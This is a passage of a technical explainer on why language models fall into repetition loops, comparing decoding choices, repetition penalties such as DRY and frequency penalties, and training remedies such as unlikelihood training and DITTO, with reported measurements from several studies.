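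So the decoder's temperature still caused many of the loops in the middle row. The bottom row uses pure sampling. Llama-3.1-8B had no loops that ran to the limit there, so in that model such loops needed a decoder that sharpened or cut the distribution. Qwen3-4B had 24, or nearly 7% of its outputs, and its learned distribution, fed with its own output, produced them without any decoding rule contributing.

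This differs from the older evidence on GPT-2 Large, which ended no more passages in a loop under pure sampling than human writers did. The task may explain some of the difference. Tables and records are supposed to repeat their layout, so an accidental duplicate differs little from what the user wanted. Qwen3-4B was also trained further to reason and follow instructions, so its probabilities are no longer just estimates of what comes next in existing documents.

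Pure sampling also has a drawback as a remedy. With it, Llama-3.1-8B supplied at least 90% of the requested items in only 23% of its outputs, compared with 53% at the default settings.

### Is another repetition the right prediction?

Even a perfect predictor would show self-reinforcement. If a page has repeated one line forty times, the next line will probably be the same. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who writes about language models, and the independent researcher Gwern Branwen argued online about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and whether this means that self-reinforcement in language models is not a defect.

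On nostalgebraist's account, a loop starts when the decoder happens to choose a token that makes the text slightly more repetitive than an ordinary document would be. What the model learned from ordinary documents then becomes less useful for predicting the next token. Most strange contexts are hard to continue, but a repetitive one has a single obvious continuation, which is to repeat again, and this keeps the text just as strange. Each correct guess is further evidence that the document is repetitive. The fact that a human writer would stop is little help to the model, since a human writer wouldn't have produced the earlier copies either. nostalgebraist therefore places the mistake at the start of the loop and regards the later predictions as correct updates on the text so far.

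An example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that one document in a million consists of a single sentence repeated without end, and that in all the others one sentence in 5,000 repeats the previous one, as on Wikipedia. Each repeat is then 5,000 times more likely in the endless document. After one repeat, the odds are still 200 to 1 against the document being the endless one. After two they are 25 to 1 in favour, and after three they are 125,000 to 1 in favour. A predictor that knew these frequencies exactly would therefore become nearly certain within three repeats, even if it had no preference for repetitive text.

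One of Gwern's objections was that people wouldn't give such text much probability, since they would expect the gibberish to stop at some point. Another participant replied that a reader may be sure the repetition will end eventually and still find the next copy more likely each time.

An experiment with human readers bears on this question, but only indirectly. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people passages from spoken stories one word at a time, presenting each passage two to four times in a row. At intervals, the readers had to guess the next word. On the first showing of one passage, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with that of GPT-2 Small. By the third showing, the correlation was 0.05, because GPT-2 predicted the passage almost perfectly after one showing while the readers improved only modestly.

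People clearly don't predict repeated text the way GPT-2 does, but this seems to be because they fail to remember the text rather than because they doubt it will repeat. The readers in the experiment knew that the passages would repeat, but the passages were 40 to 100 words long. They would have had no trouble remembering a five-word loop, so the experiment doesn't support Gwern's claim about what people expect.

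Gwern also doubted that larger models were doing any better. nostalgebraist had predicted that larger models would make the initial misstep less often but would be no less confident once a text was already repetitive. Chen and Wang's measurements fit both parts of the prediction fairly well. On the same prompts, Qwen3.6-35B looped in 4.5% of its outputs and Qwen3-4B in 15.6%, although the larger model is also from a newer generation.

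Larger models are not consistently less likely to continue a loop once it has begun. Chen and Wang started from three copies of a span and calculated the chance that top-p sampling at 0.9 would continue the loop to the end of the measurement, up to 200 copies. The average chance was 27% for Qwen3-1.7B, 37% for Qwen3-4B and 70% for Qwen3-8B. In the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model was slightly less likely to continue than the smaller one.

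Another of Gwern's objections holds even if nostalgebraist is right. He wanted to improve text by searching through many continuations and keeping the most probable, and he complained that any such search ends up in a loop, however much computing power it has. One participant suggested that a search over whole texts would avoid the misstep that starts a loop, since the misstep is improbable. But a misstep with a probability of 1 in 5,000 lowers the probability of the whole text only about as much as three or four tokens of ordinary human prose, at the average probability of 0.081 that GPT-2 Large gave to human text. This happens once, and each later token in the loop barely lowers the total. The total can therefore be useless as a measure of quality even if each prediction inside the loop is correct.

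The correct-updating account has the most trouble explaining the 24 loops that Qwen3-4B produced under pure sampling. If a model's probabilities matched human-written tables and lists, pure sampling would produce endless loops about as rarely as people do. Either Qwen3-4B makes the missteps too often, or it becomes confident on too little evidence. The count of finished loops doesn't show which.

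### Do other kinds of model escape?

Gwern objected that if repetition were simply the right prediction, other kinds of models should get stuck in loops too. His counterexamples were text diffusion models and image-GPT, which generates pictures piece by piece, but he said he wasn't sure about all the alternatives because few people used them to write long texts.

A diffusion language model starts with noise or a row of blanks and refines all the positions together over many steps, rather than generating text from left to right. Newer diffusion models are much better than the early ones, and they do produce repetitive text.

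*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies ELF, a family of models that work on lists of numbers representing tokens and turn them into words only at the last step. It measures repetition as the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared in the same text. This share averaged 7.28% in the smallest of the three ELF models tested, and 90% of that model's texts were more repetitive than 95% of BBC news articles. The same was true of 36% of texts from LangFlow and 30% from Plaid, two other models of this type.

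The cause was again a form of feedback. These models use self-conditioning: each refinement step receives the previous step's guess at the finished text. Repetition rose as the researchers increased the strength of this signal from zero, and a model trained without self-conditioning produced almost none. The feedback in ELF runs from one draft of the whole text to the next, before the model has chosen any words, whereas in an ordinary language model it runs from one word to the next.

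ELF's texts reuse words and phrases too often, but this fault is milder than a repetition loop. Their repetition rate is 7%, while greedy decoding in Xu and colleagues' experiments gave 44% by a similar measure, on texts of only 100 tokens.

Masked diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill in some of them at each step, provide a closer match to a loop. In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) ran one such model, LLaDA, with two rules for choosing which blanks to fill. Filling the positions where the model was most confident led to between 64% and 81% of four-token sequences being repeated, while filling them in random order produced no repetition. The first rule is partly greedy, so the result resembles the comparison between greedy decoding and pure sampling in GPT-2. Yang and Pan's early tests missed the repetition because they stopped at 128 tokens, and it built up over 512. That may be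 one reason earlier users of such models didn't notice it.

Other reports of repetition in diffusion models suggest different mechanisms. *TDGNet* (2026) describes Dream-7B collapsing into repeated punctuation. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) finds that models that describe images repeat more, mostly a few function words, when they fill more positions per step. It proposes that this happens because every position starts from the same blank token.

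Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tokens are Anchors*, found heavy repetition in another image-describing model when it reused earlier calculations to save time. The repeated words appeared where uncertainty in the network's deeper layers stayed unusually high. In an ordinary loop, by contrast, the model predicts the next token with near certainty. Repetitive output alone therefore doesn't show that the text was easy for the model to predict.

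Models that generate something other than text can also loop. Some speech systems work like language models, predicting a sequence of codes that each represent a slice of sound. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes an "infinite loop issue" with nucleus sampling in such a system. Its remedy is to sample again from the full distribution when a code recurs too often. This brings back the codes that truncation had excluded, including ones that could end the loop. *MARS6* (2025), another speech model, normally uses top-p at 0.2, which leaves a single candidate whenever the most likely code has a probability of 0.2 or more. If the audio is unrealistically short, the system raises p by 0.2 and tries again.

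Most of Gwern's comparison has therefore failed, but these findings don't cover image-GPT. His evidence there was informal, as he had seen hundreds of its pictures and no loops. Image-GPT also builds on its own output one piece at a time, so if a careful count confirmed his observation, it would show that feedback alone is not enough to cause a loop. The learned distribution would also have to respond to repetition as strongly as it does in text and speech.

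## What do repetition penalties fix, and what do they break?

Truncation can trap a model in a loop. Repetition penalties are meant to prevent or end such loops by making tokens that have already appeared less likely.

Penalties act on the scores (logits) that the network gives every token. The decoder turns a score z into a probability by computing a weight, eᶻ, for each token and rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1. Subtracting d from a token's score therefore multiplies its weight by e⁻ᵈ before the rescaling. Suppose "all" had already appeared before "So long and thanks for", and the decoder subtracted 1 from its score. Its weight would fall from 0.44 to 0.16, and its probability after rescaling would be 0.22. The most likely word would then be "the", at 0.46.

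### Penalties on single tokens

The most widely copied repetition penalty comes from *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. When asked for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability, but random sampling will sometimes pick Sydney or Melbourne. Greedy decoding gives the right answer but tends to loop. To keep the accuracy without the loops, Keskar and colleagues used greedy decoding but divided the score of every token already generated by a number θ, about 1.2. They noted that this works only if the model's learned distribution is reliable enough.

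The original formula had a flaw. Scores can be negative, and dividing −2 by 1.2 gives −1.67, which makes the token more likely. A developer reported the problem to Hugging Face in 2019, and the standard version now treats the two cases differently:

- if z is zero or positive, the new score is z/θ;
- if z is negative, the new score is z × θ.

Two other common penalties subtract from a token's score. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount if the token has appeared at least once. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount α for each time the token has appeared, so the score of a token used ten times drops by 10α.

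### Why the same setting differs between models

The corrected formula treats scores above zero differently from scores below it, but zero is an arbitrary point on the scale. Adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, because the extra factor of e⁵ cancels in the division. Training shapes only the probabilities, so it doesn't determine where zero falls.

Suppose a token that has already appeared has a score of 4 and its closest rival, which hasn't appeared, has 3. Dividing the first score by θ = 1.3 lowers it to 3.08, so the token stays ahead. Adding 5 to every score before the penalty leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but the penalty then lowers the repeated token's score from 9 to 6.92, below the rival's 8, so greedy decoding picks the rival.

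In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) measured how much this matters. He ran five models twice with θ = 1.3, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. Between 58% and 96% of the greedily chosen tokens differed between the two runs. Most of these differences follow from a few early changes, since two texts that have diverged tend to stay different. But a presence penalty produced no differences in 40,000 positions per model.

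The share of already-used tokens with positive scores varies widely between real models. It was 17% in GPT-2 and 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A penalty of 1.3 therefore mostly multiplies scores in GPT-2 and mostly divides them in Qwen, so a setting that works well for one model may not work well for another.

The penalty can also damage text that requires repetition. JSON, a common format for structured data, uses the same quotation marks, commas and brackets throughout. Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for JSON that matched 200 real-world specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. Most of the outputs that were still valid were nearly empty, with few symbols for the penalty to affect.

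One repair applies the penalty to the logarithm of each used token's probability instead of its raw score. These logarithms are never positive and don't depend on where the raw scores' zero point lies. The penalty then amounts to raising each used token's probability to the power θ before rescaling. At θ = 1.3, the rate of valid JSON returned to 97%. But the repaired penalty is much weaker. If a loop token has a probability of 0.99 and its only rival has 0.01, θ would have to exceed 458 for greedy decoding to switch to the rival. On six of the seven models Hollows calibrated, no θ up to 10 suppressed repetition as much as the ordinary penalty did at 1.3.

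Hollows says presence and frequency penalties are also immune to the JSON damage. That seems too generous, since any penalty on commas can make a model choose another token where a comma is needed. When Chen and Wang applied a frequency penalty of 0.1 to two models, valid JSON fell from 12 to 7 outputs out of 45 in one and from 6 to 2 in the other, though these numbers are small.

### Penalties on repeated sequences

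A text may need fifty newlines, but it probably doesn't need the same twenty-word sentence fifty times, so several methods check for repeated runs of tokens.

The bluntest is n-gram blocking, which forbids any run of n tokens from occurring twice.

Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, took their method from file compression. A Lempel-Ziv compressor, the kind behind gzip, replaces a passage that occurred recently with a short instruction to go back some distance and copy. A token that continues the copied passage adds almost nothing to the compressed file, while an unexpected token adds a lot. The LZ penalty adds α × ΔC to each token's score, where ΔC is the number of bits the token would add:

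- about 17 for a token that hasn't appeared in the last 512, with a vocabulary of 128,000;
- log₂ δ for a token that last appeared δ tokens ago but doesn't continue a copied passage, which is 6.6 at a distance of 100;
- between −1 and 0 for a token that does continue one.

With α = 0.15, continuing a copied passage costs a token up to 2.7 points relative to one that is new to the window.

The LZ penalty was tested on two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, with science and mathematics questions and a limit of 24,000 tokens. At low temperatures, up to about 4% of outputs still degenerated with the best multiplicative penalty. With the LZ penalty, almost none did, and accuracy stayed the same.

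The frequency penalty did worst, even at low strengths. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so the penalty on common tokens such as spaces grows until the decoder can hardly use them. In one QwQ-32B output, one token repeated until its penalty grew too large, then another began repeating.

DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") is popular among people who run models on their own computers, and llama.cpp includes it. For each candidate token, it finds the longest run at the end of the text that also occurred earlier and was followed by that token. If the run is n tokens long and n is at least 2, the default settings subtract

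0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻²

from the candidate's score. This is 0.8 for a run of two tokens, 4.3 for five and 70 for ten. To protect formatting, DRY has sequence breakers, which by default are newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. It never penalises a breaker, and a matching run can't extend across one.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, using three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They generated more than 16,000 texts of up to 256 tokens and counted the steps at which the chosen token extended a copied run of at least four tokens. The comparison is not neutral, because Weidmann invented DRY.

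| Method | Steps that extended a copied run |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| Four-token blocking | 4.3% |
| Random changes, as frequent as DRY's | 12.1% |

In the control (last row), penalising random tokens as often as DRY intervened hardly changed the result, so DRY must work by targeting copied runs and not just by disturbing the distribution.

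Human judges compared 600 pairs of outputs from a 7-billion-parameter model. For avoiding loops, they preferred DRY to no penalty in 48% of comparisons and preferred no penalty in 7%. For formatting, they preferred DRY to a multiplicative penalty of 1.15 by 64% to 8%, and some complained that the multiplicative penalty had broken bulleted lists.

These texts were short, though, and came from pure sampling, which rarely produces endless loops in prose. The measure also includes copying that the user wanted. On prompts that called for refrains and repeated labels, DRY cut the rate of copied runs by about half, which counts as an improvement on this measure.

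### Which penalties can free a locked loop?

A loop position locks under top-p when the token that continues the loop takes up the whole threshold by itself. Chen and Wang worked out what a penalty does to that condition. If the penalty lowers the loop token's score by d and leaves its rivals alone, it lowers the token's log-odds by d. With top-p at 0.9, the position therefore stays locked as long as

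ln(q/(1 − q)) − d ≥ 2.197,

where q is the probability the network gives the loop token and 2.197 is the log-odds of 0.9. Without a penalty, the lock begins at q = 0.9. A penalty of 1 moves that point to 0.961, a penalty of 2 to 0.985 and a penalty of 3 to 0.9945. Established loops often exceed all of these.

So the important question is whether the penalty keeps growing as the loop does. Chen and Wang sort the methods this way:

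| Penalty | Amount taken off the loop token after n copies | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Presence β | β | Bounded |
| Multiplicative θ | z(1 − 1/θ) for a positive score z | Bounded if z is |
| Frequency α, last W tokens | At most αW | Bounded |
| Frequency α, whole text | At least αn | Grows steadily |
| DRY, no breaker in the loop | Multiplies with every copy | Grows exponentially |
| DRY, with breakers in the loop | Depends on the gap between breakers | Bounded |

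In ten of their eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the test spans locked. A frequency penalty of 0.5 applied to only the last 64 tokens left 56% to 99% locked, while the same penalty applied to the whole text eventually freed every span.

A growing penalty doesn't guarantee an escape from repetition, because the alternatives may be getting less likely too. If every plausible next token has already appeared, a presence penalty subtracts the same amount from all their scores and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Chen and Wang's guarantee therefore requires unused tokens to keep some minimum share of the probability.

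The LZ penalty isn't in their table, but it is bounded, with a maximum of 2.7. With the top-p of 0.95 that Ginart and colleagues used, it can't break a loop once the repeated token's probability is above about 0.996. It still worked well, probably because it discourages copying from the start. A bounded penalty can therefore prevent loops that it would be too weak to end once they had strengthened.

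A penalty that grows with each repetition has the opposite weakness. Chen and Wang applied a frequency penalty of 0.1 over the last 4,096 tokens while Llama-3.1-8B wrote 360 tables, lists and data records. Loops that ran to the length limit fell from 54 to 7, but the number of outputs containing a loop rose from 58 to 85. The model also supplied 43% of the requested items, down from 66%.

### DRY's blind spot

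DRY's breakers protect formatting, but they also limit its penalty. If a model keeps repeating the line "Status: OK", the colon and the newline interrupt the match every few tokens, so DRY measures only a very short repeated sequence, however many times the line has appeared.

If the longest stretch without a breaker has g tokens, the matching run can't exceed g − 1, and DRY's penalty can't exceed 0.8 × 1.75ᵍ⁻³. For g = 6 the maximum penalty is 4.3, so a loop token with a probability above about 0.998 is still very likely to be chosen. For g = 8 it is 13.1, which is enough to break most loops.

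To test this, Chen and Wang inserted colons at fixed intervals into ordinary sentences and measured how many repeated spans stayed locked with DRY switched on. With a colon every six tokens, 61% stayed locked. With one every eight tokens, only 1 of 415 did. When they used semicolons, which aren't breakers, DRY freed every span. The pattern also held in their free-running tests. DRY failed to prevent 199 loops across six models, and in all of them the longest stretch without a breaker was seven tokens or fewer.

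Removing the breakers would close the gap but make structured output less reliable. In Chen and Wang's tests, removing them eliminated detected loops on two models, but valid JSON outputs fell from 14 to 8 out of 45 on one and from 12 to 5 on the other. Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY penalised a structurally necessary token at 28.4% of steps without breakers, compared with 1.2% with them.

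Chen and Wang's alternative is a count term, c, which is the number of times the candidate token has already followed the last 24 tokens, ignoring breakers. If c is at least 2, the decoder subtracts 0.8 × 3ᶜ⁻² from the candidate's score. The penalty therefore triples with each extra copy, from 0.8 at a count of two to 7.2 at four and 64.8 at six, and stops growing only when the copies fill the 4,096 tokens it looks back over.

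They tested it on 1,800 structured outputs from five models, each with a limit of 3,000 tokens. When a sampler uses both DRY and the count term, only the larger penalty applies.

| Sampler | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' defaults | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| With the count term alone | 92 | 1 |

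The count term acts only after a few copies, so it doesn't prevent a loop from starting. On the two models Chen and Wang examined most closely, loops that still appeared with DRY and the count term typically ended after five or six repetitions.

### The cost of discouraging useful copying

Mathematical working often repeats expressions, and DRY starts penalising a repeated sequence at its third token. Chen and Wang tested two models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500, a harder set.

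| Model and test | Default accuracy | With DRY | Change with count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | −1.0 points |

DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Some of the errors were miscopying. In one solution, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. Many other solutions ran out of space before reaching an answer. The count term alone changed accuracy so little that the differences could be due to chance.

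Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss with DRY. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B scored 92.1% without a penalty and 92.0% with DRY. The multiplicative penalty lowered the score to 88.4%, and four-token blocking to 81.2%.

Part of the disagreement comes from how far back DRY checked for repetition: 1,024 tokens in their tests and 4,096 in Chen and Wang's. When Chen and Wang shortened the range to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B recovered 5 points on MATH-500 but was still 9.2 points below its default score. Llama-3.1-8B barely changed. Model size may explain much of the rest, because a larger model may prefer the correct token by a wide enough margin that the penalty doesn't change its choice. This is a guess, since the two groups used different models for the mathematics tests.

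DRY does even more harm when a prompt asks for repetition. Chen and Wang used twelve prompts that asked for exact copies, such as the same sentence eight times or a chorus after every verse. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 95% of attempts by default and 10% with DRY, while Qwen3-4B fell from 91% to 12%. Adding the count term made no difference on these prompts. On a stricter set of sixteen prompts, the count term alone recovered about half of what DRY had lost.

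Strong multiplicative penalties can also make a model write invalid code. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* mainly tests small edits to a network's weights, but it also tests how a penalty affects a long program in the language Rust. With the penalty set to 1.30, 22 of 30 programs from Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented or invalid code. For example, after using Rust's real command `writeln!`, the model began writing `writable!`, which doesn't exist.

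The same setting turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus", because "that" had appeared earlier and the penalty had made it less likely.

None of the Rust programs were corrupted at a penalty of 1.15, and the much larger Gemma 4 31B wrote clean code even at 1.30. The test used a single prompt, so 1.15 may not be safe for other tasks.

### Does stopping a loop show why it began?

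All these penalties respond only to repetition in the text, so they interfere with a requested chorus or a mathematical derivation as well as with a loop. They reveal little about why a loop began, as does the three-token rule, which would end the unicorn loop whatever its cause.

Repetition penalties reveal something about what keeps a loop going, because the penalty needed to break the loop measures how much more probable the network makes the next copy than the alternatives. Chen and Wang's results show that this gap can be too large for any modest fixed penalty to close. But the measurement is taken when the text already contains copies, so it can't show whether the network's confidence is justified.

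Sometimes the penalty replaces one kind of repetition with another. When Chen and Wang added DRY, the total number of loops across four sets of tests fell by more than half, but loops with breakers at least every six tokens rose from 70 to 83. Some outputs that DRY kept from repeating a long sentence apparently repeated a shorter pattern instead, which DRY couldn't penalise enough to prevent.

A repetition penalty had a similar effect on Gemma 4 31B when the model was asked to list facts it had trouble recalling, such as the episodes of a television series. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a multiplicative penalty of 1.15 reduced its exact loops from 24 to 4 in 48 attempts. But attempts that ran out of space while the model was still correcting itself rose from 6 to 17, and the number that finished normally rose only from 16 to 18, because a penalty can't supply a missing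 episode title. The outcome depends on the model, since the 26B model in the same family finished 29 attempts with the penalty, up from 14.

When a model shifts from one kind of repetition to another, it might seem to be pursuing predictable text by whatever means remain. One of Chen and Wang's tests produced an even more suggestive example, in which models had to copy a fixed note into every record of a table or data file and DRY penalised the copying. Later copies contained extra spaces, which broke the match and so avoided the penalty.

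The model can do this without planning to evade the penalty. After DRY lowers the score of the correct next token, the most likely remaining token may be the same word with an extra space before it. The penalty then no longer applies, so the model resumes copying. It would behave this way if it had learned only that the note should appear again, which is what the user had asked for.

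## Can a model be trained not to repeat?

Repetition penalties adjust a network's scores at every step without changing the network. Training can change the learned distribution itself, so that even greedy decoding loops less. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued that better decoders reduce repetition but leave the model's wrong probabilities in place, and that the training objective is a main reason those probabilities are wrong.

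To show the error, they gave a network real Wikipedia text and recorded its top guess for each next word. The guess had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words people actually wrote. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the biased coin, top guesses can be more repetitive than real text even when every probability is right. The results of changing the objective are better evidence.

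### A penalty inside the training objective

The usual training loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Unlikelihood training adds a term for every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the one that actually comes next:

−α ln(1 − p_c)

Here p_c is the probability the model gave to the earlier token c, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero when p_c is zero and grows without limit as p_c approaches 1.

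Suppose the training text continues "So long and thanks for" with "all", and "the" has appeared earlier in the passage. The usual loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. With α = 1, the added term is −ln(1 − 0.33), or 0.40. Training changes the network's parameters to reduce the total. The table shows what would happen if one step could change the four scores directly, with a step size of 1, which is far larger than in real training.

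| Next token | Probability before | Score change, usual loss | Probability after | Score change, with unlikelihood | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | +0.56 | 0.64 | +0.78 | 0.71 |
| the | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.66 | 0.13 |
| your | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| that | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.06 |

The usual loss raises the correct token's score by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other token's score by that token's probability. The added term doubles the reduction for "the".

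This version trains only on text that people wrote, so the model never meets its own loops. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version:

1. Take the first 50 tokens of a passage.
2. Let the model continue it for 100 tokens with greedy decoding.
3. Mark each token in the continuation that belongs to a repeated run of four.
4. Add −ln(1 − p) to the loss for each marked token, where p is the probability the model gave it.

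Half of the updates used this loss and half used the original training loss. The procedure took 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 for the original training.

### Same perplexity, different text

Welleck and colleagues tested the methods on Wikipedia articles. They measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences in a 100-word continuation that had appeared earlier in the same continuation.

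| Training | Perplexity on human text | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 25.64 | 44.2% | 52.3% |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 26.91 | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 25.42 | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Both | 26.72 | 5.8% | 1.3% |

The rate in human text was 0.6%.

The first and third rows support one of the paper's main claims, that two models with the same perplexity can generate very different text. The models predict human writing about equally well, yet under beam search one repeats itself 27 times as often as the other. This is possible because perplexity measures predictions about human documents, which almost never contain loops, so it reflects little of how a model assigns probabilities once its own output has started to repeat. The sequence-level training changed mostly those probabilities. On human text, the share of top guesses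 that repeated a recent word fell only from 62.7% to 60.9%.

Human judges also preferred the retrained models. Crowdworkers saw two continuations of the same opening and chose the more natural one. When both models used beam search, they picked the model trained with both losses over the original in 82% of comparisons. When the original used nucleus sampling, they picked the retrained model 59% of the time, which could have been chance. A smaller group of language researchers, who didn't know which model was which, preferred the retrained model to the original with nucleus sampling 83% of the time.

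The method also worked on a pretrained model. Sequence-level training cut the repetition of GPT-2 Medium from 50.6% to 4.2%, while ordinary training on the same articles only cut it to 46.0%. In this case, though, sequence-level training left the model with a higher perplexity than ordinary training did, 18.49 compared with 15.82.

One of their control experiments complicates the explanation. They penalised a random 10% of the tokens the model generated, rather than repeated sequences, and greedy repetition still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. When DRY's inventors tried random penalties during decoding, repetition hardly changed. This difference is probably because so much of the greedy output was repetition that random penalties often fell on repeated tokens, and the effect of training carried over to later texts.

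### What else does the penalty change?

The training step above pushed "your" down less than the usual loss would have. In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticise unlikelihood training for this side effect, in which pushing one token down pushes unrelated tokens up.

Inside a loop the effect is larger. Suppose the repeated token has a probability of 0.90, the correct next token 0.05 and an unrelated token 0.05. The usual loss would lower the unrelated token's score by 0.05, but adding the unlikelihood term with α = 1 raises it by 0.40. The score rises instead of falling once the repeated token's probability exceeds 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 in this example. If the unrelated token has also appeared earlier and is penalized too, its score still rises by 0.35.

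In *Straight to the Gradient*, Lin, Han and Joty (2021) make the more serious claim that, above the same threshold, unlikelihood training lowers the correct token's probability. This appears to be a mistake. They reason that training shrinks the gradient's size, but training follows the gradient's direction, and the correct token's score rises by 1.40 in this example.

Jiang and colleagues' alternative, the contrastive token objective, compares scores directly. It adds this term to the usual loss:

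ln(1 + Σ exp(z_c − z))

Here z is the score of the correct token, and the sum runs over the scores z_c of the last 60 tokens, except any that match the correct one. In the loop example, this term lowers the repeated token's score by 0.95, raises the correct token's score by 0.95 and does not change the score of an unrelated new token.

With GPT-2 Small and greedy decoding, the contrastive objective reduced repeated four-token sequences from 50.9% to 0.8%, below the human rate of 1.1%. Unlikelihood training with both losses reached 14.4%, though Jiang and colleagues had to train it at a tenth of the learning rate to avoid ungrammatical output. The contrastive objective worsened perplexity on short passages, from 26 to 64. When Jiang and colleagues excluded highly repetitive outputs, human judges had no significant preference between the two methods. The contrastive model still occasionally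 produced loops.

Xu and colleagues object that unlikelihood training penalises repetition whether or not the text needs it. Names and set phrases have to recur in a long article. The method does exempt a token when it is the actual next token, but this isn't enough to keep the probabilities accurate. Suppose a name used earlier comes next half the time, and a new word comes next the other half. With α = 1, the average loss is lowest when the model gives the name a probability of one third, so a model that learned its objective perfectly would underestimate how often the name comes next.

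In this two-word case, the training halves the odds of the repeated word, exactly as a presence penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, would. The penalty is now inside the network but still bounded, so if another repetition has a true probability of 0.99, the trained model gives it 0.98. ScaleGrad, proposed by Lin and colleagues, is bounded too. During training, it multiplies the probabilities of unused tokens by a number such as 0.2 and rescales, so the network learns to favour new words to compensate. With a factor of 0.2, this amounts to a presence penalty of ln 5, or 1.61, for a perfect learner.

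This may be why neither method stopped self-reinforcement. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to models trained with unlikelihood and with ScaleGrad, the probability of another copy still rose with almost every repetition.

### Training on artificial loops

Xu and colleagues' own remedy, DITTO, targets self-reinforcement directly. They take a sentence from the training text, repeat it until it fills the model's input, and train the model to expect each copy less than the one before. The loss for a token in one of the later copies is

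−ln(1 − |p − λp′|)

where p is the token's probability in this copy and p′ its probability in the previous copy. With λ = 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 last time should have 0.4 this time. If the model gives it 0.9 instead, the loss is 0.69. The training treats p′ as fixed, so the model can't reduce the loss by changing its earlier prediction. Half of the updates use ordinary text, which still teaches the model to reuse names and phrases.

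After this training, the probability of another copy fell quickly as the number of repetitions grew. The table compares the methods on Wikipedia with greedy decoding. MAUVE measures how similar generated text is to human text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Perplexity | Repeated four-word sequences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 25.68 | 44.2% | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, both kinds | 25.95 | 7.6% | 0.48 |
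| ScaleGrad | 25.84 | 23.0% | 0.74 |
| DITTO | 24.33 | 22.0% | 0.77 |

Reducing repetition is a poor goal by itself. DITTO left about three times as much repetition as unlikelihood training, but human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues say that the unlikelihood model's continuations usually had little to do with the opening.

DITTO also bears on the argument that another repetition is the correct prediction. If predicting ordinary documents well required strong self-reinforcement, removing it should have raised perplexity, but perplexity fell slightly. Whole sentences rarely repeat on Wikipedia, so predicting that repetition would stop did not hurt the model's perplexity there. Text such as tables and refrains, where another copy is often the right prediction, would be a harder test than the articles and news summaries that Xu and colleagues used.

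### Entering a loop and staying in it

Training can also make looping worse. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. They counted a text as degenerate when one repeated sequence took up a large share of it. Under greedy decoding, 26.6% of a Llama model's texts were degenerate before pruning and 63.1% after the usual procedure of removing part of each layer and retraining briefly. Under nucleus sampling, the rate rose from 5.9% to 12.4%. The decoder was the same before and after, so the increase came from the network, but the pruning, the retraining or both could have caused it.

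Lee and colleagues distinguish the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. Halving the risk of entry only halves the number of loops, but a small drop in the chance of staying, from 0.99 to 0.95 per token, cuts the share of loops that last 60 tokens from 55% to less than 5%.

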